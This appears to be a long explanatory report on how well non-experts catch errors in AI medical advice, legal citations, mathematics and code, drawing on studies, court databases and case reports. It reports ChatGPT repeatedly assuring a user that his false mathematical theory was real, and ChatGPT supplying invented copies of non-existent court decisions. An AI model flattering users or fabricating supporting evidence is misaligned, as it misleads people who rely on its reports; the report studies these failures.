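Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action in each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants in three groups talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

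| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | better than participants using a model | about the same as participants using a model |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using AI. In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, co-author Adam Mahdi concludes that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". His conclusion fits the results for naming conditions better than the results for choosing what to do, because the models alone chose correctly only a little more than half the time.

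Much of the loss had causes other than people missing an error. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of cases. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message containing only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. A sensible answer to an incomplete description can be wrong about the patient without containing a visible mistake. In other cases the model was at fault. In two replies, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario, which in one case was "Saudi Arabia".

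Participants also missed relevant conditions that the models had mentioned. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but participants named one in only about one third of their final answers. They may have forgotten the right suggestion, not realised that it mattered, or considered it and preferred a wrong one.

The study's closest measure of error-catching compares the conditions the models suggested with those in participants' final lists. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34% correct, so participants did only slightly better than that. The comparison is rough because participants could also list conditions the models had not suggested.

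Some of the models' mistakes would have been obvious to anyone in Britain. In one conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and then Australia's emergency number. Other mistakes were impossible to detect from a single conversation. Two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Each user saw only one reply, so neither could compare the two as Bean and colleagues did.

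The models in this study date from 2024. Later models have more medical knowledge, but in *Hx2Dx* (2026) every model was still significantly less accurate when it had to ask for information than when it received the complete case. GPT Luna 6 ranked first with the complete case but third in conversation. The accuracy gap exists partly because a complete case can include test results that point straight to the diagnosis.

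Conversation need not reduce accuracy as much as it did for Bean and colleagues' participants. When GPT-4o played the patient and consulted the same three models, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Human patients evidently behave differently from simulated ones, for example by leaving out symptoms or asking narrow questions like "Could this be related to stress?"

### A poisoning after a plausible answer

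*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of mental illness. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and his doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

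The man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). He had studied nutrition in college and was surprised that the literature dealt only with cutting down on sodium. He decided to eliminate chloride from his diet as an experiment. After reading on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He recovered during a three-week hospital stay.

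His doctors never saw the conversation, so they don't know whether ChatGPT recommended eating bromide. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

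If the man's account is right, a true statement in the wrong context misled him. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, and the doctors suspected that the statement referred to cleaning. Searching whether sodium bromide is safe to eat would probably have saved him, but he had no obvious reason to doubt the answer. His background in nutrition may have made things worse, because it helped him come up with the experiment but evidently didn't teach him enough to see the danger.

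### Why mistakes in medical advice stay hidden

Bad medical advice is harder to notice than a bad recipe because its effects can take months to appear and can then look like something else. The man with bromide poisoning developed acne, tiredness, insomnia and slight problems with coordination, none of which points clearly to a salt substitute. By the time he was seriously ill, he blamed his neighbour. DeVerna and colleagues argue that many such harms are never discovered. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassured may never connect a late diagnosis with that advice, and nobody outside the company has a record of the conversation.

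Most minor illnesses also go away without treatment, which makes poor advice look good. Suppose 100 people with a headache and disturbed vision follow a chatbot's advice to rest and drink water, and 97 of them have something that passes by itself. Those 97 feel better and, as far as they can tell, have a reason to trust the chatbot next time. If it had sent all 100 to a doctor, the same 97 might have felt it had wasted their time. Most of them would then learn from experience to prefer the advice to rest, even though it endangered the other three.

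The right medical advice often depends on details that the patient has not been asked for. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* points out that a cough or breathlessness can come from a passing infection or from a blood clot in the lung. What the patient should do depends on how the symptom began, how severe it is, what other illnesses they have and what their usual health is like. A reply can therefore be correct in general but dangerous for the person reading it. A doctor would notice that the chatbot had not asked about a recent operation or a swollen leg, but most patients would think the reply was complete.

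### What patients know about their own case

Patients know more than doctors about only one medical subject, which is themselves. If a chatbot advises someone to keep taking a drug they stopped last year, they will notice at once. A doctor who reads the same advice without the patient's records may see nothing wrong with it.

*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) examined how seven models answered patients who needed help with their care. Two of the five recurring failures were assuming facts that the model could not see and ignoring information already in the conversation. A patient can notice these errors without medical training, for example by looking at the bandage the model made assumptions about or remembering an answer they had already typed. More medical background made the models' errors less frequent but did not eliminate them.

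Some of Bean and colleagues' participants also steered a model away from its mistakes. One apparently withheld some information on purpose, then used it to test the model's suggestions. This is a clever way to check a diagnosis without medical training, because a correct diagnosis should fit facts the model hasn't seen. The test isn't conclusive, since a wrong diagnosis may fit them too.

Researchers know little about how often patients catch errors about themselves. Participants in the studies by Denecke and Gabarron, Shekar and colleagues, and Bean and colleagues imagined being someone else, so they couldn't check the advice against their own medical history. These experiments may underestimate what real patients notice. But real patients may also be frightened or in pain, which could make them less careful.

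What patients know about themselves helps them most when a reply says something false about them, and much less when it leaves something out. For example, someone with kidney disease who asks about back pain may get a recommendation for ibuprofen, which can damage the kidneys further. The patient knows about the disease but may not know that it makes ibuprofen risky, and nothing in the reply contradicts what they know. A doctor would ask about kidney disease, but AI can mislead doctors too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had been right on their own gave in to incorrect advice about a third of the time.

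The chatbot could make this error much easier to catch by asking about kidney disease, or by adding that its advice assumes healthy kidneys. The patient could then correct it without knowing how the drug works.

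## Legal advice and invented court cases

A patient may never learn that a chatbot's advice was wrong, but when an AI error reaches a court, the other side gains by finding it. Judges often describe these errors in their decisions, so law has an unusually good public record of AI mistakes that people caught.

Many of the mistakes concern case citations. Courts in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom rely on earlier decisions, so people arguing in court cite decisions that support them. An AI system can invent a case or cite a real one that doesn't support the argument. A non-lawyer can expose an invented case with a search, but recognizing that a real case has been misused usually takes legal training.

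### Checking an invented case and a real one

The best-known invented cases come from *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim in New York against an airline. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of court decisions, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

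A reader can check such a case by entering its citation, which normally gives a volume and page in a published series of decisions, into a search tool. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recommends Citation Lookup, a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project. An invented citation may lead nowhere or to a different case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "995 F.2d 348", cited for a case called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. The citation belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, and a reader can see the problem by comparing the names.

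If the tool finds nothing, a second search is sensible, because a free database may not hold every decision. Asking the chatbot for the text doesn't replace that search, because the chatbot may invent the text too. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations in *Mata*, the claimant's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

A brief that Liu and colleagues examined contains an error that is harder to catch, a real case cited for something it does not say. A lawyer wrote that in *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a Pennsylvania appeal court had said that people suing for defamation must show the precise content and origin of the statement. Looking up the case confirms only its name, court and year. Searching the decision for the lawyer's words is not enough, because the court could have made the same point in different ones. The reader has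 to work through the decision and recognise that none of it deals with identifying the defamatory words. Skimming is risky because a misused case may well come from a related area of law, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns.

A case that does support the point can still be useless if a later court has overruled it. Lawyers check this with a citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a decision, but the established citators require a paid subscription. A citator's warning is easy to see, but it is harder to work out whether the later court rejected the relevant point or another part of the decision. Cases from another state or country are similarly hard to judge, because the citation usually shows where a case comes from but not whether a local court has to follow it.

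The table below expands one by Hicks.

| Error | What a free look-up shows | What exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Nothing, or a different case | The look-up itself |
| Invented quotation from a real case | A real case | Searching the decision for the quoted words |
| Real case that does not support the point | A real case | Reading the decision and understanding it |
| Overruled case | A real case | A citator, and knowing which part of the decision no longer stands |
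| Case from another jurisdiction | A real case | Knowing which courts' decisions count locally |
| Argument that harms the client | Nothing to look up | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Invented quotations are easier to catch than the other errors involving real cases. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a filing that correctly cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* but quoted two sentences that are not in the decision. Anyone who searched the decision for those sentences would have found that they were missing.

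### Who relied on invented cases, and who noticed

Charlotin's database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Most of the people responsible were representing themselves, but many were lawyers. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 1,492 US entries in October 2026, of which 885 (59%) involved self-represented people and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and had already reached 361 for 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classifies 64% of the UK entries as self-represented people and 18% as lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Law360 Canada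 counted 111 Canadian decisions, of which 87 involved self-represented people. These figures don't show which group makes the mistake more often, because nobody knows how many filings each group writes with AI.

Lawyers know how to look up a case, so the invented ones they file suggest a lack of vigilance rather than competence. Liu and colleagues note that some lawyers told courts they had lacked the time to check. Answers from a paid specialist tool also need checking. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions filings that a federal court reviewed in October 2026, whose author admitted taking legal claims from an AI tool on Westlaw, a major legal database, without confirming them.

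Self-represented people are in a weaker position because, as courts have observed, they lack access to commercial databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. Lack of database access matters most for catching overruled and misused cases, since a free search is enough to catch many invented ones. But people who don't know that a chatbot can make up a case have no reason to search. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) adds that self-represented people may find a wrong answer more credible when it matches a mistaken belief they already hold about the law.

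Coming across invented cases may make people more careful. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 law students in India about how often they check AI-generated citations. Those who had come across invented citations several times averaged 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Students who check more citations may also find more fakes simply because they check more.

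The database doesn't record who noticed each error, so the evidence comes from individual cases. In *Mata*, both the airline's lawyers and the court raised the problem. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the plaintiff's lawyers found six non-existent cases in the defendant's opening brief. The defendant's side then filed more, and the appeal papers eventually contained 23 fake citations. Everyone who noticed had legal training, and the lawyers were reading an opponent's argument, which is very different from reading advice one hopes is true.

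Courts still miss some invented cases. Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* describes a court order that denied a wife's petition partly on the basis of two fictitious cases. The errors came to light after she appealed, and would probably have gone unnoticed if she hadn't.

The database's main limitation is that it records only errors that people caught, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of errors people catch. It probably also overrepresents invented cases, because misused real ones are harder to catch. And it leaves out most bad advice that never reaches a court, such as a wrong answer that persuades a tenant to move out.

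### Advice outside the courtroom

In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 153 Reddit posts, written between January 2023 and January 2026, in which people described using AI for their own legal problems. Only 17.3% of the posts mentioned an independent check, such as consulting a lawyer, an official source or a second AI model. Separately, in 19.6% of the posts, the poster asked other Reddit users about the AI's advice while there was still time to change course. Some of the other posters may have checked without saying so.

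A few errors were discovered in time. One person nearly failed to deliver court papers to a defendant because the AI had invented a court address. Anyone could have checked the address, but invented or incorrect law or citations, which were involved in 13.1% of the posts, can be much harder to recognise.

Among posts that reported a clear result, good outcomes outnumbered bad ones by about 20 to 1. People may be more likely to post about successes, and a good outcome doesn't prove that the advice was correct. In one post, a landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving a formal letter that cited the law. A landlord might do that to avoid a dispute, even if the letter is wrong.

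Asking other people online works best if someone who knows the law replies. On Reddit's legal forums, about two thirds of the reactions discussed the substance of the problem, but the average post received only 2.5 reactions. Posts on forums about AI tools received an average of 38.4 reactions, and about one in nine of those discussed the substance.

### What experiments with non-lawyers have measured

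The best-known experiments on AI legal advice tested whether people preferred it and could recognise it, but not whether they caught errors in it. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 288 people living in the United Kingdom. The researchers obtained one answer from GPT-4o and one from a lawyer to each of 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law.

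In the first experiment, 100 people each read nine AI answers and nine lawyers' answers, and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each. The half who did not know the source of each answer gave the AI's answers an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. Among the half who knew, the averages were 7.42 and 7.30, too close to count as a real difference. In a second experiment, 78 people who did not know the sources also preferred the AI's answers.

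In the third experiment, 110 people tried to tell which answers came from AI and did only slightly better than chance. Their average score was 0.59, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1.

Some of the answers suggest that errors would have been hard to catch. One person asked about a fence after the council had rejected its colour and material. GPT-4o advised complying with the council to avoid fines. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and the rules restrict colour and material only in special cases, such as conservation areas. If the lawyer was right, many people in this position who followed GPT-4o's advice would give up a choice the law allows them. Most non-lawyers would see nothing wrong with the advice, because obeying the council sounds prudent.

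Another person asked about a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated that name and based its answer on it, while the lawyer presumed the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. A reader could have searched for the name, but Schneiders and colleagues did not ask participants to judge whether the answers were correct.

*Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton thesis, also measured trust. More than 900 people read a legal scenario and consulted a chatbot about it, some after seeing a warning. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust, but this result doesn't show whether the participants noticed any mistakes.

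No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have planted errors in AI legal advice and measured how many non-lawyers caught them, apart from tests of oversight methods in which non-lawyers judged questions of contract and evidence law. We expect non-lawyers would do badly at catching overruled or misused cases, since the high school graduates scored close to chance on engineering problems.

### Subtler errors in legal AI tools

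Invented cases may be getting less common. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

Earlier tests were less encouraging. Liu and colleagues had eight versions of ChatGPT write legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. For early models, about 25% of the citations were non-existent or had the wrong case name. That share fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Models released since may have improved again.

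Misused legal authorities seem to be a growing part of the problem. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a US appeal court's remark in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law. Such errors also predate AI. Above the Law (2026) describes a brief that cited cases that had been bad law for decades. After months of investigation, the judge concluded that nobody had used generative AI.

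Specialist tools make these mistakes too. *Commit or Abstain?* cites earlier tests in which commercial legal research tools gave hallucinated answers to 17–33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis about the insanity defence in Missouri. The answer sounded reasonable but misstated the case it cited.

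More recent tests have found errors that a look-up would not reveal. In early 2026, John and colleagues gave three AI systems 60 problems in Indian contract law. Ten concerned an area that changed in 2018, when an amendment made ordering people to carry out their contracts the general rule rather than a matter of the judge's discretion. ChatGPT got 70% of these ten right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%, although ChatGPT had made no mistakes on the first 20 problems, which covered long-settled law. On 31.7% of the 60 problems, Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10. The systems were told to answer like a senior judge, which may have encouraged that confidence. Hicks cites research from November 2026 in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

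A non-lawyer could ask a second AI system to check the citations. Verma tested this in a study published in August 2026, using real citations from court opinions. Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one in some citations, and in others changed only the page number, so that the cited page no longer supported the point. The AI models received the text of the cited case or page and had to decide whether it supported the point.

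| AI checker | Unrelated cases flagged | Wrong pages flagged | Valid citations flagged | d′ for wrong pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 1.4 |

The models caught nearly every unrelated case but often accepted a wrong page if it was on the right topic. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages of the 14 model set-ups tested, but it also flagged more than a third of the valid citations.

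An AI checker that can search legal databases still raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 legal search tools and had it check excerpts from legal briefs. It caught 84.4% of the planted errors, including 83.2% of the misrepresented cases, but their reported scores imply that only about 41% of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test were wrong, so in a brief with fewer errors, an even smaller share of the flags would be correct. A non-lawyer would have to read and understand the cases to tell which flags were right.

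## Mathematics and code, where checking is sometimes easier than producing

Someone who can't cook can still tell that a soup is too salty. People often judge things they could not have made themselves, which suggests a hopeful argument about AI:

1. Checking an answer is easier than producing it.
2. Non-experts can do the easier task.
3. Therefore non-experts can check answers that they could not have produced.

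If checking an answer were easier than producing it, it would matter much less that AI systems know more than their users. The argument looks strongest in mathematics and programming, because an amateur can confirm some answers there beyond doubt in a few minutes.

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it and still be too hard for a non-expert. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to find a proof. Reading the proof takes far less time, but only someone with years of training can follow it. Other readers may notice a superficial mistake but can't detect a serious flaw in the reasoning.

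*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics teaching, similarly distinguishes easy checks of limited scope from checks that take nearly as much skill as doing the work. Osano concludes that students should hand over to AI only as much as they can verify independently. The high school graduates show why this limit matters. They could follow the engineering problems but judged the answers little better than chance.

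Checking is not always easier than producing, because an answer that only looks correct is easy to produce even when a correct one is hard. An AI model can write a page of plausible algebra in seconds, and a reader may need an hour to find the line with the error.

### Answers that anyone can confirm

Suppose a chatbot claims that 8051 = 83 × 97. Someone looking for these factors by hand might divide 8051 by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, and would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking the claim takes one multiplication. 83 × 100 is 8300, and subtracting 83 × 3 (249) leaves 8051. The reader can do this without knowing how the chatbot found the factors or whether it is usually right.

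The two factors are a certificate, which is information that lets someone confirm a claim by a short, routine procedure. A completed sudoku certifies that the puzzle has a solution, and a train itinerary certifies that someone can get from Lisbon to Warsaw in two days, provided the trains run. Some methods of scalable oversight try to split hard answers into parts that are about this easy to check.

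A check confirms only the claim it tests, so even in school algebra, an omission is harder to catch than a wrong statement. If a chatbot says that x = 5 solves x² − 7x + 10 = 0, a reader can put 5 into the equation and get 25 − 35 + 10 = 0. This confirms that 5 is a solution, but it doesn't show the reader that 2 is also a solution.

### Answers that pass every spot check

Suppose a chatbot claims that n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n. A careful reader might test a few values.

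| n | n² + n + 41 | Prime? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | Yes |
| 1 | 43 | Yes |
| 2 | 47 | Yes |
| 10 | 151 | Yes |
| 39 | 1601 | Yes |
| 40 | 1681 = 41 × 41 | No |

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, so a reader could run 40 checks in a row without finding anything wrong. Random checks can also miss the error, because only 14 of the first 100 values are not prime. Someone who tests five different random values of n below 100 has a 46% chance of finding only primes.

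A reader who is comfortable with algebra can see without spot checks that n² + n + 41 is not always prime. If n is 41, the formula becomes 41² + 41 + 41, and 41 divides every term. A reader who lacks the little mathematics needed to notice this can work through dozens of examples and become more and more confident in the false claim.

The number 40 is a counterexample, which is enough to prove the claim false. But a chatbot that asserts the claim won't supply that number, so the reader has to find it. If a claim about all whole numbers is true, examples can't confirm it. That takes a proof, and following a proof usually takes training.

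Many everyday answers are more like the claim about primes than the factorisation. "This drug is safe with your other medicines" means that no harmful interaction exists, and "this case is still good law" means that no later court has overruled it. One counterexample would refute either statement, but a few reassuring search results can't prove either.

### What the P versus NP question implies

In computer science, P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. The P versus NP question asks whether these classes are the same. Most researchers expect that they differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

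The theory of NP doesn't show that AI answers are generally easier to check than to produce. NP includes only problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check quickly, so the theory can't show that a chatbot's answer about kidney disease has one. It also doesn't guarantee such certificates for "no" answers. A completed sudoku grid shows that a puzzle has a solution, but there may be no comparably short way to show that a very large puzzle has none.

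The theory also concerns computers following an exact rule, whereas a person has to understand the question and may not know what would count as a correct answer. Certificates would be just as useful to that person even if P were proved equal to NP, because multiplying 83 by 97 would still confirm the factorisation.

News about related problems is easy to misread in the same way. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. OpenAI announced that its models had generated a proof that the hypothesis is false (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't establish that P equals NP (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). A method can take less than exponential time and still be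 much too slow to count as quick.

### Learners with a textbook and a faulty chatbot

Even when a check is easy, people have to decide to make it. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and was programmed to make specific factual errors about the topics learners were studying. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes the set-up and results.

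The 177 participants were college students and adult learners. As they worked through practice problems, they could ask the chatbot for help at any time and use an online textbook and a search engine. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants could earn a small bonus for reporting errors.

On average, participants had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who encountered errors averaged 25–30% on the practice problems, compared with 60–66% in a group whose chatbot made none. Some may have noticed an error without reporting it, but their low scores suggest that most of them believed the chatbot. The study was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap, but the gap is so large that they probably don't explain most of it.

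These learners caught far fewer errors than the people who judged short medical replies in Denecke and Gabarron's survey. One likely reason is that the survey participants were asked to judge every reply, while the statistics learners were trying to solve problems and had to interrupt their work to question the chatbot.

Interviews and surveys showed that some learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This is often an efficient way for experts to decide what to check, but it fails for beginners, who know too little to notice most conflicts and may hold mistaken beliefs of their own.

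A chatbot might tell a student that a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the result is due to luck. This is a common misunderstanding. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| What the student already believes | If the chatbot gives the wrong definition | If the chatbot gives the right definition |
|---|---|---|
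| The right definition | Sees a conflict and checks | Sees no conflict |
| Nothing about p-values | Sees no conflict | Sees no conflict |
| The popular misunderstanding | Sees no conflict | Sees a conflict and checks |

Students check a chatbot's definition against the textbook when it conflicts with what they believe, so only those who already know the right definition check a wrong one. A student who misunderstands the definition opens the textbook when the chatbot is right, which may correct the misunderstanding but doesn't help them catch errors.

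The learners could have caught many of these errors by checking the textbook, so by the usual definition they had reached a vigilance limit. But their lack of knowledge was part of the reason they didn't check, since some were new to the topic and assumed that the chatbot knew better. According to Stevens News, participants who trusted the chatbot less reported errors more often, while non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots reported fewer. Participants who knew less about statistics also had larger drops in performance.

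Tiffany Li, who led the study, suggests introducing such chatbots only after students have learned the basics. A wrong answer would then be more likely to contradict something they already know, but the people who most need help would have to go without the chatbot.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested two changes to a chatbot's replies. One of them, shortening the replies, helped learners detect errors involving logical fallacies, perhaps because the argument was easier to follow in less text. But learners did not consult other resources any more often, so shorter replies probably do little for errors that learners can catch only by looking something up.

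The other version of the chatbot always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its incorrect answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Constant hedging, like a general warning, doesn't help learners tell which answers are wrong, and Li and colleagues conclude that signals of uncertainty need to be more credible. A chatbot would be more useful if it expressed doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong, but it would have to recognise those cases.

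### A false discovery that ChatGPT confirmed

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, asked for checks, as Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in *The New York Times* in August 2025. That May, he had asked ChatGPT a question about pi. Over the next three weeks, the conversation grew into what the chatbot presented as a revolutionary mathematical theory. It told Brooks that the theory could break the encryption that protects online communication, and he contacted government agencies to warn them.

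Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether his theory was real, and it kept reassuring him. He eventually described the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him the chance of it being true was close to zero. When he then confronted ChatGPT, it said the theory was not real.

Brooks suspected an error early on, which most of the statistics learners did not, but he kept asking the chatbot that had made the error to check for it. A mathematician might have seen that the theory had no clear content, whereas Brooks could only see that it used mathematical language and that the chatbot remained confident.

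Brooks could easily have tested the claim that the theory could break encryption by asking ChatGPT to decrypt a message that somebody else had encrypted. Brooks wouldn't have needed to understand the theory, because a readable message would have shown that the decryption worked. The test works only if neither Brooks nor ChatGPT knows the message beforehand, since a chatbot can easily invent an impressive demonstration.

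Gemini gave Brooks a second opinion, but it did not provide a certificate either. The opinion was valuable mainly because Gemini had not spent three weeks developing the theory. Brooks still had to decide which chatbot to believe, and another user's second chatbot might agree with the first.

### Software tests

Brooks would not have faced that choice with a check that didn't require trusting the author. Programmers use such checks all the time. A software test, for example, runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. If a program should add 20% tax to a price, a test can enter £50 and check that it returns £60. The tester doesn't have to read the code or know whether a person or an AI wrote it.

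A non-programmer can often write useful tests for a program because they know what it is for. A shop owner is a better judge of what a customer should pay than the AI system that wrote the checkout page. The tests are much less helpful for cases the owner doesn't think of.

Suppose an AI system builds a page where customers can see their orders. The business owner logs in as a test customer, finds the order, and sees that the total and delivery date are correct. But the page's web address ends in the order number, 1041, and anyone who changes it to 1042 can see another customer's name, address and purchases. The owner could have found this flaw by changing one digit, but had no reason to try.

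In *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, a review of research on teaching programming with AI, Mahmoud (2026) makes the general point that generated code can work correctly on its own and still be insecure, hard to maintain or wrong for the people who need it. Students can also submit working code without knowing how to test it adequately. Asking the AI to write the tests as well may not solve this, because it can overlook the same problem in both the code and the tests.

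Security is particularly hard to test because it concerns what a program must never do. The owner wants to know that no customer can see another's order by any route. Passing tests support that claim only for the routes tested, just as the values from 0 to 39 supported the claim about primes only for those values. A security specialist does better because they know where such programs usually fail and test those places first.

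Mahmoud recommends having students practice on output that is subtly wrong, or right for the wrong reason, and teaching them to use independent checks. These include tests, written specifications and threat models, which describe who might attack a system and how. With a good threat model, a non-programmer could probably have found the flaw in the order page, but writing one requires much of the knowledge the owner lacked.

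### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, which no set of tests can do. Software can now check proofs too. Much of this work uses Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematics in an exact form. In Lean's basic design, a small trusted program called the kernel checks each proof, so nobody has to take the proof on trust (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture).

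The author states the theorem in Lean's language and then writes a proof. Lean expands the proof into very small steps, and its kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results under fixed rules. These checks are equally strict however long or elegantly written the proof is, and if any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, catches faulty steps, which people often miss. It does not accept a proof with a missing step unless the author explicitly marks the gap or assumes the missing claim as an axiom, and a reader can have Lean list both.

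A large release of AI mathematics illustrates the benefit. OpenAI announced it in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on 6 October 2026. It contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

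Running the check can itself be difficult. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines of code. The Xena post describes a first attempt to check it that quickly ran out of memory, and a second that succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic had lent for the purpose. Most readers will have to rely on somebody else to run a check of that size. Lean's kernel can also contain mistakes, and its developers have had to fix at least one that affected its reliability. But a few competent people can solve these problems for everyone else.

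### Whether the formal statement says what people think

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what its author says it means. In an example from Xena's post, the code defines "FermatsLastTheorem" as the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. But it looks right, and Lean accepts it as well-formed without checking that it matches its name.

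Someone trying to prove the statement would discover that mistake, because no proof of a false statement should pass. Mistakes that make a theorem too easy are more dangerous. For example, the author might correctly exclude zero but accidentally require n to be a multiple of 4, a case Fermat proved in the 17th century.

| Formal statement labelled "FermatsLastTheorem" | Is it true? | Can a proof pass? |
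|---|---|---|
| Zero allowed, n at least 3 | No | No |
| Positive numbers only, n at least 3 | Yes | Yes, but the proof is extremely hard |
| Positive numbers only, n a multiple of 4 | Yes | Yes, with a short proof known for centuries |

Someone who saw only the label and Lean's passing result could not tell the last two rows apart, but a mathematician who knows Lean would easily see the difference from a line or two of code.

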